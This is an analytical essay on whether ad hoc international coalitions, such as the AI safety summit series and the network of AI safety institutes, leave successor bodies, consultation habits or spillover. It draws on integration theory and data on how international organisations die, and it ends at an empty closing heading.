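# Whether single-purpose international AI coalitions leave lasting institutions

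## What counts as a single-purpose coalition, and what can it leave behind?

In November 2023, delegations from 28 states and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the safety of advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. They signed a declaration on the risks, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In November 2024, a network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed technical bodies that test and study such systems, held its first meeting. Governments formed these loose groups around a single purpose and without a treaty, as they often do when a problem looks urgent and existing organisations look slow.

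Three years after the Bletchley summit, observers disagree about what remains. On 10 November 2026 AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects on society based at Stanford University, published its first general report in five years. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, the report concluded that international consultations since the summit had made no progress and that only cooperation between the United States and China could produce rules. A week later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted ten other countries with bodies similar to Britain's AI Security Institute, often set up with British help. Both accounts could be correct, because the first concerns rules that the leading powers would obey and the second concerns working public bodies. Judging what a coalition left behind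 therefore requires first deciding what sort of group it was and what would count as a remnant.

### Short notice, one task, limited time

*Ad hoc coalitions in global governance* (Reykers, Karlsrud and colleagues, 2023) defines an ad hoc coalition as an autonomous arrangement that its members set up at short notice, for a specific task and for a limited time. Reykers and colleagues argue that this type is common, but that scholars missed it altogether when they sorted international arrangements mostly by how formal they were and who belonged to them.

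All three features are necessary. Short notice separates the coalition from bodies created through years of treaty negotiation. The specific task gives members a point at which they can say they have finished, which a general discussion forum lacks. Temporariness is the hardest to check because it depends on what the founders expected at the start, whatever happened afterwards. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) recall in *Cooperation under Autonomy* that the leaders who met at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975 planned a single summit. The group they started is now the G7 and meets every year. Its survival would need much less explanation if they had planned annual meetings from the start.

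Whether a group counts as a single-purpose coalition also depends on its autonomy. A working party that an existing organisation creates, staffs and can dissolve is part of that organisation, however quickly it formed.

Ad hoc coalitions differ from two longer-lived forms. An informal intergovernmental organisation is a group of states that meets regularly without a founding treaty and usually without a permanent secretariat, the staff who prepare a group's meetings, keep its records and follow up its decisions. A formal intergovernmental organisation has at least three member states, a treaty, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. The diplomacy of nuclear weapons and missiles supplies an example of each form:

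- **Ad hoc coalition.** In April 1977 President Carter proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Delegations began work that October on how states could use nuclear power without spreading the means to make weapons. They delivered their findings in February 1980 and stopped.
- **Informal organisation.** The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime meet regularly and follow a common export policy for a fixed list of missile equipment. No treaty obliges them to.
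- **Formal organisation.** The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on a treaty and employs a permanent staff in Vienna.

The boundaries between these forms are not sharp. Vabulas and Snidal, whose dataset covers 149 informal organisations founded since 1815, treat "formal" and "informal" as ideal types and document more than 200 close calls. Some groups have a secretariat but no treaty, while the Eurogroup of finance ministers has had a treaty basis since 2009 but has no secretariat. *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, which presents a dataset on the memberships of 195 countries, draws the line differently. It classes as informal any organisation that its members founded with a non-binding instrument, and by that measure about a third of operating international organisations are informal. A group that hires permanent staff but signs no treaty therefore leaves Vabulas and Snidal's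 "pure" category but can still count as informal under the second definition. Claims that a temporary group has "become formal" mean little unless readers know which definition the claimant is using.

Formality and duration are also separate. States can easily abandon an informal organisation because it has no bureaucracy with an interest in defending it. Its members still expect to meet again, whereas the members of an ad hoc coalition expect from the start to disband.

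### Three legacies and the evidence for each

A coalition can leave a **successor institution**, which is a body that takes over its functions, staff, members or assets, with or without a legal link. Most of the evidence for succession is in documents. A founding text may name the predecessor, or the predecessor's budget may move to the new body. Staff may change employer but keep the same duties, and the new body may keep using a database or testing method that the old one built. Researchers who study what happens to defunct organisations trace the legal mandate and the assets separately. A successor does not have to inherit everything, but it must inherit something that still serves a function, so an archived website would not qualify.

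The second possibility is a **habit of consultation**, which exists when officials keep up regular contact that no summit or founding task requires. In 2024 Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, stressed that steady technical work between summits was critical, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* Contact in those quieter months is better evidence of this habit than contact in the weeks before a summit, when officials have to work together on the communiqué.

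In November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. This was practical cooperation, but the network of institutes first met that same month, so the test cannot show what the two would have done without a meeting to prepare for. Stronger evidence would be officials who compare test results, or call each other about an incident, in a year with no summit and after a change of government. The best evidence would be contact between people who never attended the founding meetings, since a friendship between two directors can end when either changes jobs.

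Outsiders will miss some of what a coalition leaves behind. Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal groups partly because these usually let them talk without recorded votes or a paper trail. A thin public record is therefore weak evidence that a habit is absent. It is much stronger evidence against a successor institution, because a body with staff and a budget is hard to hide.

**Spillover** is the most demanding of the three. It means that cooperation extends from its first task to other subjects and that the joint body gains authority as it does so. Showing it requires evidence of both new subjects on the agenda and new powers, such as a common budget, a right to inspect or decisions that members accept as binding. The Weimar Triangle shows only the first. France, Germany and Poland created it in 1991 to help with political reconciliation, and ten years later they were using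 it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. Relations within the group cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and in 2018 Angela Merkel tried to revive it for talks on energy, Russia and refugees. Vabulas and Snidal describe the three governments adapting the group as their circumstances changed, but nothing in their account suggests that the governments gave it any power over themselves. A longer agenda may be a sign of decline if members add subjects because they can no longer agree on the original one.

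### Names, meetings and declarations

A new name is weak evidence that a coalition has left something lasting behind. When members rename an informal group or replace it with another, Vabulas and Snidal code it under its latest name. They therefore count the G22, which met in 1998, and the G33, which superseded it in 1999, as a single continuing body. The rule is sensible for a dataset, which would otherwise record a group as ending each time governments changed its name, but it means that continuity in the list doesn't show whether the work continued. The network of AI safety institutes has also changed its name since 2024, and the change alone doesn't show whether its members test more models together or fewer.

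Further meetings are slightly better evidence. For most of the groups in their dataset, Vabulas and Snidal record an ending only after ten years without activity, so one meeting in a decade can keep a group from being recorded as ended. For judging legacy, it matters more whether the participants took up unfinished work at the meeting and whether anyone had done anything since the last one.

Declarations are the easiest thing for a coalition to produce. The AI100 report said that the texts from AI meetings and conferences had neither legal force nor any effect on norms. The Bletchley Declaration plainly has no legal force, but neither does the Missile Technology Control Regime, and its members still apply a common export policy. The claim that matters is the one about norms, which is empirical. Evidence against it would be a ministry that assigned staff to a commitment, a regulator that used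 the text in a decision, or a developer that changed a testing procedure because of it. A later declaration that repeats the earlier one would not be evidence of an effect on norms.

Even a solid institution is a coalition's legacy only if the coalition contributed to it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that the world was nearing a turning point in AI. His government plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Charter" on keeping AI under human control, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, is again asking other states to agree on the safety of advanced AI, but Burnham's stated reason was the recent pace of the technology, and a government that had never hosted a summit could have given the same one. The British institute is a more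 promising connection. The government wants to offer the institute's expertise to other states, and the institute intends to publish proposed safety standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If the charter were based on tests that the institute had developed with its foreign partners, it would have a real link to Bletchley. For now it is a British proposal that no other government has adopted.

The institutes pose the same problem. Britain and the United States both launched theirs in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, but the summit may not have caused both. Digital Watch notes that the American institute operated under an order from President Biden. The sudden spread of generative AI had also alarmed lawmakers on several continents at once, and governments responding to the same shock will act similarly whether or not they influence one another.

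Japan's institute may have grown out of the British model, the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, or both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri include it among the bodies that followed the British model, "often with UK assistance". Digital Watch describes it as established in 2024 as part of the Hiroshima process, a separate initiative that Japan had led. Judging how much each influence mattered would require documents or testimony from Tokyo showing who advised on the design, which text the founding decision cited, and whether British staff went there. The phrase "often with UK assistance" is a good lead, but it does not identify which of the ten institutes had help or how much difference it made.

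### The AI groups

Four groups come up repeatedly in discussions of AI safety between governments. The Network was founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. REAIM stands for "responsible AI in the military domain".

| Group | Founded | Members | Stated purpose at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
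| REAIM summits | February 2023, The Hague | No fixed membership; hosts invite governments and others | Responsible development and use of AI by armed forces |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023 | The G7 states, with the European Union | Common principles for generative and other advanced AI |
| AI summit series | November 2023, Bletchley Park | No fixed membership; each host invites governments, companies and researchers | Understanding and managing the safety risks of advanced AI |
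| The Network | May 2024; first meeting November 2024 | At founding: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Joint research and good practice in testing AI models |

None of them fits the definition of an ad hoc coalition completely, and they miss it in different places.

The Hiroshima process comes closest to having a time limit. The G7 leaders launched it in May 2023 and asked for discussions by the end of that year, which gave it a narrow task and something like a deadline. But it lacks autonomy. The G7 is an informal organisation nearly fifty years older than the process, and its members could draw on the G7's chair, officials and annual summits. If the process has lasted, the G7's own longevity may be part of the reason.

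REAIM is independent and has a distinct subject. It began less suddenly, since governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The organisers of the first summit set no end date for the meetings.

Governments assembled the Network within about six months of the first institutes and gave it a technical job with no closing date. It is better described as a link between agencies than as an informal organisation in Vabulas and Snidal's strict sense, which excludes networks of lower-level officials who settle technical questions and cannot make broad political commitments for their states. The legacy one would most expect from such a body is a habit of consultation, which is also the legacy that outsiders find hardest to observe.

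The summit series is the most prominent of the four and the hardest to classify. It began like a single-purpose coalition. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Bletchley meeting in June 2023 and held it less than five months later, on a single subject and outside any existing organisation. But the series was never clearly temporary. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration already looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and countries have since agreed to host well in advance. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. According to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, and Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, wants the Geneva summit to produce a joint declaration that governments would develop further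 a year later.

All this makes the series look increasingly like an informal organisation, though one without members. Vabulas and Snidal exclude ad hoc conferences and include groups that organise recurrent meetings, and a summit whose host draws up a new guest list each time falls somewhere between the two. The past hosts are the closest thing to a permanent core, and Switzerland plans to invite them to Geneva, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). A fifth summit would be weaker evidence of a lasting institution than the second G7 summit was, because the leaders at Rambouillet had not planned to meet again and changed their minds, whereas the governments at Bletchley had said from the start that they would.

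## Why might cooperation on one task last or spread?

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked mostly in Britain, gave an early and influential answer. By the late 1930s the League of Nations had proved unable to deal with international crises, and many internationalists hoped for a world state or some other global political organisation (Rosenboim, 2013). Mitrany, who wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948) that he represented "an anxiety" rather than a theory, preferred to start from practical needs.

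Functionalism is a theory of how cooperation on one task can spread to others. Experts from several countries first cooperate on a shared problem, such as controlling a disease. The people who benefit come to value the arrangement and give it some of the loyalty they used to reserve for their own state. This makes further cooperation easier, so the experts take on more problems. *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) describes the end point as the moment when loyalties to these arrangements greatly exceed loyalties to national authorities.

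Functionalists also held that an organisation's task should determine its form and scope. A body that manages a river needs only the states along its banks. *Experiments in international administration* (2015) traces some of Mitrany's inspiration to Arthur Salter, who promoted committees of experts with direct links to national ministries. Mitrany's ideas had some influence on the design of the United Nations' specialized agencies, according to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998).

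On this view, a single-purpose coalition can matter even if it does not last. If a body's form follows from its task, it has little reason to continue once the need has gone, but demand for similar bodies should spread among the people it helped. This is a problem for groups whose work the public never sees, because outsiders have no reason to become loyal to them.

### Spillover in coal and steel

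Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, developed a version of this argument that researchers could check against a real case. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which France proposed in 1950 and six states founded under a fifty-year treaty. Germany's neighbours feared it would again dominate heavy industry. Jean Monnet, the plan's chief architect, hoped joint management of coal and steel would be a first step towards a united Europe.

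The Community had a single purpose and an end date, but it was much stronger than an ad hoc coalition. Its executive, the High Authority, could fine firms, and a court settled disputes. A council of national ministers had to approve the main policies. Spillover theory therefore began with a body that had powers no summit series has.

Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors shift their loyalties, expectations and activities to a new centre. The result would be "a new political community, superimposed over the pre-existing ones". Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, notes that Haas and his followers differed from Mitrany in two ways. They expected integration to happen within regions, and they were more interested in how organised groups changed their minds than in mass opinion. Haas called the mechanism of integration spillover,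 which later writers divided into functional, political and cultivated forms.

Functional spillover occurs because one sector depends on another. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, illustrate it with transport. Suppose six governments abolish their tariffs on steel. A French mill can compete in Germany on equal terms only if the railways charge it the same freight rates as its German rivals, since a higher rate would work like a tariff. Governments that want a common market in steel must therefore also agree on transport, and an agreement on transport will raise further subjects.

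The six governments ran into this problem and left it unsolved. The treaty required equal transport rates for all steel firms, but Alter and Steinberg (2007) show in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that discriminatory railway rates continued to give local producers a hidden subsidy. The governments also rejected a proposal for a transport community. The sectors did depend on each other, as Haas argued, but this put pressure only on governments that wanted the common market to work, and most of the six preferred to protect their own producers.

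Niemann and Schmitter accept that functional pressure has no effect until the people in charge find it compelling. They think this is likelier when the original goal is very important and cannot be achieved without the further step. The European Union's later single market met both conditions. Once governments had decided to stop checking people at their internal borders, they needed common rules for the external ones. They also needed to coordinate asylum policy, because a liberal policy in one state would undermine a restrictive policy in a neighbouring one.

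Political spillover works through people who stand to gain from integration. Haas expected firms, unions and parties to notice that the important decisions now came from the High Authority, to organise at that level and to press for more integration. In coal and steel, the organising came late (the European steel firms' association, Eurofer, dates from 1976), and loyalties did not shift to the European level. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany did ask for European intervention, but Alter and Steinberg interpret this as the old wish for state support, directed at a different authority. They found constituencies for and against particular policies but none for integration itself.

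In cultivated spillover, the joint body's own staff push for wider cooperation. They want a larger role, they know every government's position, and they can put together deals in which each side gives something up and gains something else. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community tried this during the coal glut of the late 1950s, when it asked the member states to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted its help, but Germany, France and Italy refused. A few years earlier, after admitting that most firms ignored its rules on published prices, it had allowed them to deviate from those prices by up to 2.5 percent. French and Italian producers challenged the concession, and the court declared it illegal. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only actor that anyone really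 held to the rules.

Supporters of the theory could still point to 1958, when the same six states launched the European Economic Community, which covered far more of the economy. But the governments gave the new institutions weaker means of enforcement. The High Authority could fine violators and withhold payments from them, whereas the new Commission could only bring a case that might end in a declaration that a state had broken its obligations. If spillover requires both more subjects and more joint authority, the launch of the Economic Community met only the first requirement.

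The Coal and Steel Community's clearest contribution was legal. Governments used its treaty as the standard text when they negotiated the common market. They also copied its preliminary ruling procedure, which lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European court and which became extremely important to the later Union. This suggests that a single-purpose body can provide the design for a successor even when it fails to create political demand for one.

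### More subjects or more authority

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, revised the theory in a 1970 article. He distinguished a body's scope, the range of subjects its members settle jointly, from its level of authority, its power to make decisions for them. Governments can change one without changing the other, or increase one while reducing the other.

| Strategy | Scope | Authority | What governments do |
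|---|---|---|---|
| Spill-over | Wider | Greater | Give the joint body new subjects and new powers |
| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged | Set up separate, specialised bodies that governments control |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Greater | Give the existing body more power over its original task |
| Retrenchment | Narrower | Greater | Deliberate more closely, but withdraw the joint institutions from some subjects |
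| Muddle-about | Wider | Less | Let officials debate many subjects while reducing their power to decide |
| Spill-back | Narrower | Less | Retreat, perhaps to the position before cooperation began |
| Encapsulation | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Make marginal changes and carry on |

The entries for retrenchment and muddle-about follow Stumpf's *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, teaching slides that draw on an early printing of Schmitter's text. By 2002 Schmitter was using "muddle-about" more loosely, for attempts to survive without changing the institutions.

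In 1981, after several years of falling demand, the member states declared a manifest crisis in steel. This allowed the Commission, the High Authority's successor, to impose mandatory quotas on about 80 percent of steel products. On the grid, this was build-up, because the Commission gained power while the subject was still steel. Observers at the time expected it to encourage integration elsewhere, but by the early 1990s governments were refusing to use the same powers again.

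In Schmitter's account, governments choose among these strategies when something goes wrong. They may think a partner is gaining more than they are, find that they cannot keep the joint task separate from other subjects, or see outside economic pressure disrupt it. Governments that consider their returns fair have no reason to change anything. Moderately dissatisfied governments tend to press for a joint body with more subjects or more money, because it would have more to redistribute. Very dissatisfied governments withdraw. Spillover therefore requires some discontent, and a coalition that satisfies all its members will probably stay as it is.

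Schmitter considered encapsulation the most likely outcome of any given crisis, meaning that governments look for an arrangement that meets their minimum common aims and then try to protect it from further disturbance. Clients of the resulting body become used to its services and unwilling to risk them for something larger. He expected spill-over to become the most likely response once joint rules had begun to change how governments and interest groups behaved at home, but he thought most international bodies would never get that far. His research on two regional schemes in Central and Latin America had found no such momentum toward spill-over.

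A coalition with one task, no staff and no binding decisions scores badly on nearly everything that Schmitter thought would produce spill-over. His theory suggests that, if it survives, it will continue in much the same form. Its members could most easily take up new subjects through spill-around, which doesn't require governments to give up any control. For example, governments that already meet to compare safety tests of AI models might create a separate forum on AI and electricity supply, with its own guest list and no new powers.

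### What repeated contact does to officials

Leon Lindberg, who developed the theory alongside Haas, paid more attention to civil servants than to firms and unions. The European Economic Community had brought thousands of national officials into frequent contact through its working groups and sub-committees. Lindberg thought that officials who expected to meet again would avoid vetoing each other's proposals outright and would look for compromises, and that in time they would turn to joint solutions out of habit. Later writers called this process *engrenage*, French for the meshing of gears.

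Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye took the idea beyond Europe in a 1974 article on "transgovernmental relations", direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets and heads of government do not closely control. Officials who meet regularly can come to see a problem in the same way, and they sometimes support their foreign counterparts against another ministry at home. An official who has worked with a foreign colleague for three years knows what that colleague can agree to, and can learn by telephone what an embassy would take weeks to find out.

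This mechanism requires the least from the coalition itself, since it needs no treaty or secretariat. The knowledge is held by people in national ministries, so it can outlast the group that brought them together. But it needs frequent contact between the people who do the work, and a technical working group that meets every month provides far more of that than a two-day annual summit of ministers.

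Genuine habits of consultation may also never lead to spillover. Schmitter expected that in most organisations contact would affect only a small bureaucratic clique, mainly interested in keeping established procedures. Niemann's revision of the theory no longer treats learning among officials as constant, but makes it depend on conditions.

### Why governments hold back

Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that Haas had misjudged what states care about. In the 1960s, he distinguished questions of welfare and trade from the "high politics" of defence and diplomacy. He argued that governments could bargain over tariffs because a gain on one product might make up for a loss on another. They would not accept such bargains over their survival or independence, so economic cooperation would not spread to security. He also doubted that outside pressure would unite the Europeans,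 because each state would react differently and those reactions would divide them.

Events soon gave his argument some support. France had already rejected a European Defence Community in 1954, and in 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Economic Community's meetings, effectively paralysing it into the following year. Schmitter conceded much of the point about security. He wrote that there is very little room for peaceful compromise on such questions and that most organisations will become encapsulated long before they reach them. He also noted that another organisation handled western Europe's external security, which left the Community free to concentrate on economics.

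The boundary is not fixed, however. States regard visas, asylum and police cooperation as close to the core of their own business, yet European governments began to handle them jointly once they had committed to open internal borders. Coal and steel were not purely economic subjects in 1950 either, since one purpose of the plan was to stop Germany from building another war machine. Hoffmann's argument is best taken to mean that the closer a subject comes to security, the more governments must want the original goal before they will share control of it. That is a problem for a coalition on advanced AI, because the most useful findings to share, such as what a model can do in a cyberattack, are also ones that intelligence agencies will want to keep to themselves.

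Haas came to doubt his own theory. In 1958 he thought spillover was more or less automatic and expected a European political community to form within the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition period. Ten years later he acknowledged the role of the "dramatic political actor", a leader like de Gaulle who does not weigh small economic gains as the theory assumed. He also admitted that he had neglected the world outside Europe. By the mid-1970s he was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent.

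Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, describe Ernst Haas as a scholar who spent his career studying how people come to redefine the ends they pursue. His early theory assumed that governments and firms would try cooperation, learn that it benefited them and want more. But people can also learn to want something other than integration, and Haas wrote in 1975 that much of the disappointment came from failing to allow for this, as Rosamond recounts. Rosamond thinks that readers have often mistaken the 1975 essay for an obituary of the theory, and in 2004 Haas did decide that revised versions were "no longer obsolescent". Those versions no longer claim that cooperation on one task automatically spreads to others. A coalition's founding interest can fade in a few years, and nothing in the revised theory guarantees that another will replace it.

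### Cheap to create and cheap to leave

These arguments all concern what happens after governments have started to cooperate. Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude begin earlier, with the choice of what kind of body to create. They use the term "low-cost institutions" for informal organisations, networks of officials and public-private partnerships. Such bodies usually cost states less to set up, run, change and leave than treaty organisations do, and usually require them to give up less sovereignty. This makes it reasonable to create one even when the benefits are uncertain, since members can leave if it fails.

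In *Is liberal internationalism worth saving?*, Karlsrud, Hofmann and Reykers find that ad hoc military coalitions are faster to set up and more flexible than United Nations peace operations, and are easily dissolved. They describe the coalitions' longer-term record as patchy. Easy exit helps explain both the speed and the patchy record. A government that knows it can leave will join sooner and with less scrutiny at home. But its partners also know it can leave, so they have little reason to invest in staff, equipment or shared methods that would lose their value if others left.

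If this is right, there should be many single-purpose coalitions, and most should disappear when the problem eases or a new government takes office. The exceptions should be groups whose members have built something hard to replace, and especially, as Celeste Wallander argued about NATO, something they can reuse for other tasks. Schmitter similarly concluded that withdrawal is easiest at the beginning, when members have invested little and few people depend on the results, and that typically a single country defects and halts the whole process.

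A group can also last because it demands little of its members. If membership requires one meeting a year and no budget, a government that has lost interest may find it easier to send a junior official than to announce that it is leaving. The group's survival is then weak evidence that anyone values it.

An expiry date can also make states willing to grant an institution more power. Alter and Steinberg argue that the expiry date in the coal and steel treaty helped persuade governments to accept strong European powers in 1981, because the Commission could not use those powers to erode national authority indefinitely unless the treaty was extended beyond 2002. They give other reasons too, including the failure of expensive national rescues and American complaints about cheap European steel. Still, founders who want a strong body may be able to get more authority for it by limiting its term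 than by making it permanent.

### What coalitions do to standing organisations

A coalition can also affect institutions it did not create. Karlsrud and Brosig (2024), in *How Ad Hoc Coalitions Deinstitutionalize International Institutions*, examine the Multinational Joint Task Force, in which Nigeria and its neighbours fight the Islamist group Boko Haram, and its changing relationship with the African Union. They argue that such coalitions can "deinstitutionalize" a standing organisation in three ways: members bypass its normal decision-making procedures, its established ways of handling a problem weaken, and money and other resources go elsewhere.

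Karlsrud and Brosig also hold existing organisations partly responsible. States turn to coalitions because an existing organisation cannot solve the problem, adapts poorly, or is locked into an unsuitable design by past choices. The African Union struggled with Boko Haram partly because of its design. Its standby force consists of regional contingents, and the insurgency crossed the line between West and Central Africa, so no single region had a clear duty to lead.

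Two years earlier, in a paper for the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2022), Brosig had argued that coalitions mostly fill gaps left by standing organisations. The task force carries out combat missions that the African Union, the European Union and the United Nations are unable or unwilling to undertake, so it takes little away from them. The organisations also remain involved. The African Union authorised the task force, which gave it a legitimacy that a small group of states could not have supplied, and other programmes deal with the political and economic grievances that soldiers cannot resolve. On this account, a coalition and a standing organisation can divide the work, provided that they do different things.

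The two positions are closer than they look. Even in the GIGA paper, Brosig accepts that troops and money committed to a coalition can't be used elsewhere, which matters most to poor states. Brosig also accepts that an organisation will find it hard to regain a role once a coalition has taken it over. By the time of that paper, funding rules had already made it easier for governments to choose coalitions. The European Peace Facility, adopted in 2021, allows the European Union to pay coalitions directly.

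A coalition can fill a real gap that its leading member helped to create. The African Union had planned an interim rapid-response force for emergencies like the one Boko Haram caused, but Nigeria never supported it, so it was not available. Nigeria then led the coalition task force that fought Boko Haram instead. A working coalition also gives governments less reason to repair the organisation they bypassed.

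Later conflicts could help decide between the two accounts. If coalitions only fill gaps, African governments should still send the standby force to conflicts that fit within one of its regions. If they form coalitions for those conflicts too, Karlsrud and Brosig's account becomes much more convincing.

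## How often do international bodies end, and what replaces them?

If governments can easily create and leave informal groups, most such groups should not last long. But researchers have mostly studied how long formal organisations last, because a treaty, an office and a budget make it easier to tell when a body begins and ends. Their usual source is the Correlates of War project, which collects historical data on wars and relations between states. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) reports that the project lists 534 formal organisations created since 1815, of which 200 have ended.

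The project's coders record an organisation as dead if its membership has fallen below three states, it has held no plenary meeting for ten years, or it no longer has a working secretariat. The ten-year wait matters little in a list that covers two centuries, but it makes the method unsuitable for judging a recent group. If the AI summits had stopped after New Delhi in 2026, coders applying the meeting rule would not record an ending until 2036. The summits would not have been on the list anyway, because they have no secretariat.

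### How formal organisations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) extended and corrected an earlier version of this list, and found that 218 of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39 percent, had ended by 2015. Successors replaced 61 of them, member states dissolved 58 outright, 48 lapsed through inactivity, 40 merged into other organisations, and four reached the end date in their treaties. The cause is unknown in the few remaining cases.

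Only four bodies expired in two centuries, so this record contains little evidence about bodies whose founders meant them to be temporary. Most treaties set no end date. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also left out ad hoc conferences and provisional tribunals, because they lack a permanent bureaucracy.

The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades. These figures do not show how long a new organisation can expect to last, because they leave out every organisation that is still running. Eleven of the 24 founded before 1900 were still working in 2015. Survival analysis also includes organisations that are still running. It counts one that has reached the age of 40 as having survived at least 40 years, even though its end date is unknown. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a common version of the method, the Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates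 how much a given feature raises or lowers the risk of ending at any age.

She ran the model twice. In the first run she counted every ending as a death, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. In the second she counted successions and mergers as survival, and could no longer distinguish the regional differences from chance. Europe's high figure therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, governments reorganising their cooperation rather than ending it.

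Security organisations stood out only in the second run, where her coefficients imply that their risk of ending was about 1.8 times that of economic organisations. Technical and scientific bodies had roughly half the risk of economic ones. They also tended to end by succession or merger, which suggests that their work was still needed. Testing AI models is technical work, but some of the results bear on national security, so a testing body could resemble either group.

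Organisations with more members also lasted longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni is cautious about this finding, because membership rises and falls with an organisation's success.

International organisations tend to end around upheavals. Of those that existed at the time, 29 percent ended in the 1940s and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. She looked more closely at the First World War, when there were still few enough organisations to compare individually. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 31 survived the war and the decade after it. The survivors included 21 of the 25 global organisations but only 3 of the 12 European ones. They also included 17 of the 19 technical organisations, several of which, such as the Universal Postal Union, still exist. The numbers are small, as she acknowledges, but they fit the wider pattern.

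### Staff numbers and flexible rules

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked whether an organisation's design affects its chances of survival. They selected 150 organisations from the Correlates of War list, most at random within each combination of region and policy field and a few, such as NATO, for their prominence. By 2014, 89 still existed and 36 had ceased to exist. Another 16 had been replaced by a new body, and 9 had been absorbed into an existing one.

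Secretariat size was the clearest predictor of whether an organisation would end. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had about a tenth to a quarter of the risk of ending that smaller ones had, depending on the model. Only four large organisations in the sample ended, three of them after German rearmament, the Second World War or the end of the Cold War.

Debre and Dijkstra suggest that officials can help an organisation survive by brokering compromises between member states, finding new tasks for it or looking for other sources of money. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for larger pledges from other governments and kept working.

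There are two reasons to treat the size of the effect with caution. First, governments give more staff to organisations they value, so a large secretariat may be a sign of support as well as a cause of survival. Debre and Dijkstra accept this and claim only a relationship. Second, they found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. They classed an organisation in this group as small if the historical literature described it but gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Some of these organisations may have had more staff than the surviving descriptions suggest, and such errors would exaggerate the link between small secretariats and organisations ending.

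More surprisingly, they found that withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures and vague mandates, which negotiators often put into treaties so that an organisation can adapt to events, had no detectable effect on survival. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first decade or so, and less likely afterwards. In one of their models, the risk of death for organisations with a specific task, relative to general-purpose ones, also grew with age.

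This counts against the argument that loose arrangements survive because they can adapt, but doesn't refute it. Debre and Dijkstra studied only formal organisations, most of which have similar clauses on amendment and withdrawal, so an effect would be hard to detect. An informal group can also change its agenda without using any such clause.

Debre and Dijkstra found that armed conflict between members had no significant effect on whether organisations survived, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that many more organisations ended around the world wars. Most of Debre and Dijkstra's models leave out both wars because they start in 1945, as one of the measures uses votes in the United Nations. But they also found no effect of conflict between members in the one model that goes back to 1815. The two findings are compatible if organisations end because a whole political order collapses, whether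 or not their own members are fighting each other.

Replacement followed a different pattern from death. It was more likely where members' preferences had diverged and where the organisation had weak powers, for example no means of settling disputes. Staff size made no clear difference, perhaps because officials have less reason to resist a replacement if they expect to work for it.

### Organisations that exist but do little

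Counting only the international organisations that have ended understates how many have become largely inactive. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52 percent were functioning, about 10 percent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 percent were "zombies", which continue to exist but show little activity. The more active organisations tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence.

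A zombie organisation can revive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni repeats Gray's example of the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped holding meetings in 1994 when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and resumed its activities in 2012. An organisation can also survive by replacing its founding task with another, which Gray treats as an exception to her three categories. Checking only whether an organisation still exists would miss both changes.

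In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. This distinguishes life, stagnation, change and decline without requiring a small group to be as busy as a large one. For the network of AI safety institutes, a useful comparison would be between the number of joint tests its members ran this year and the number they ran in its first year.

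### Measuring an afterlife

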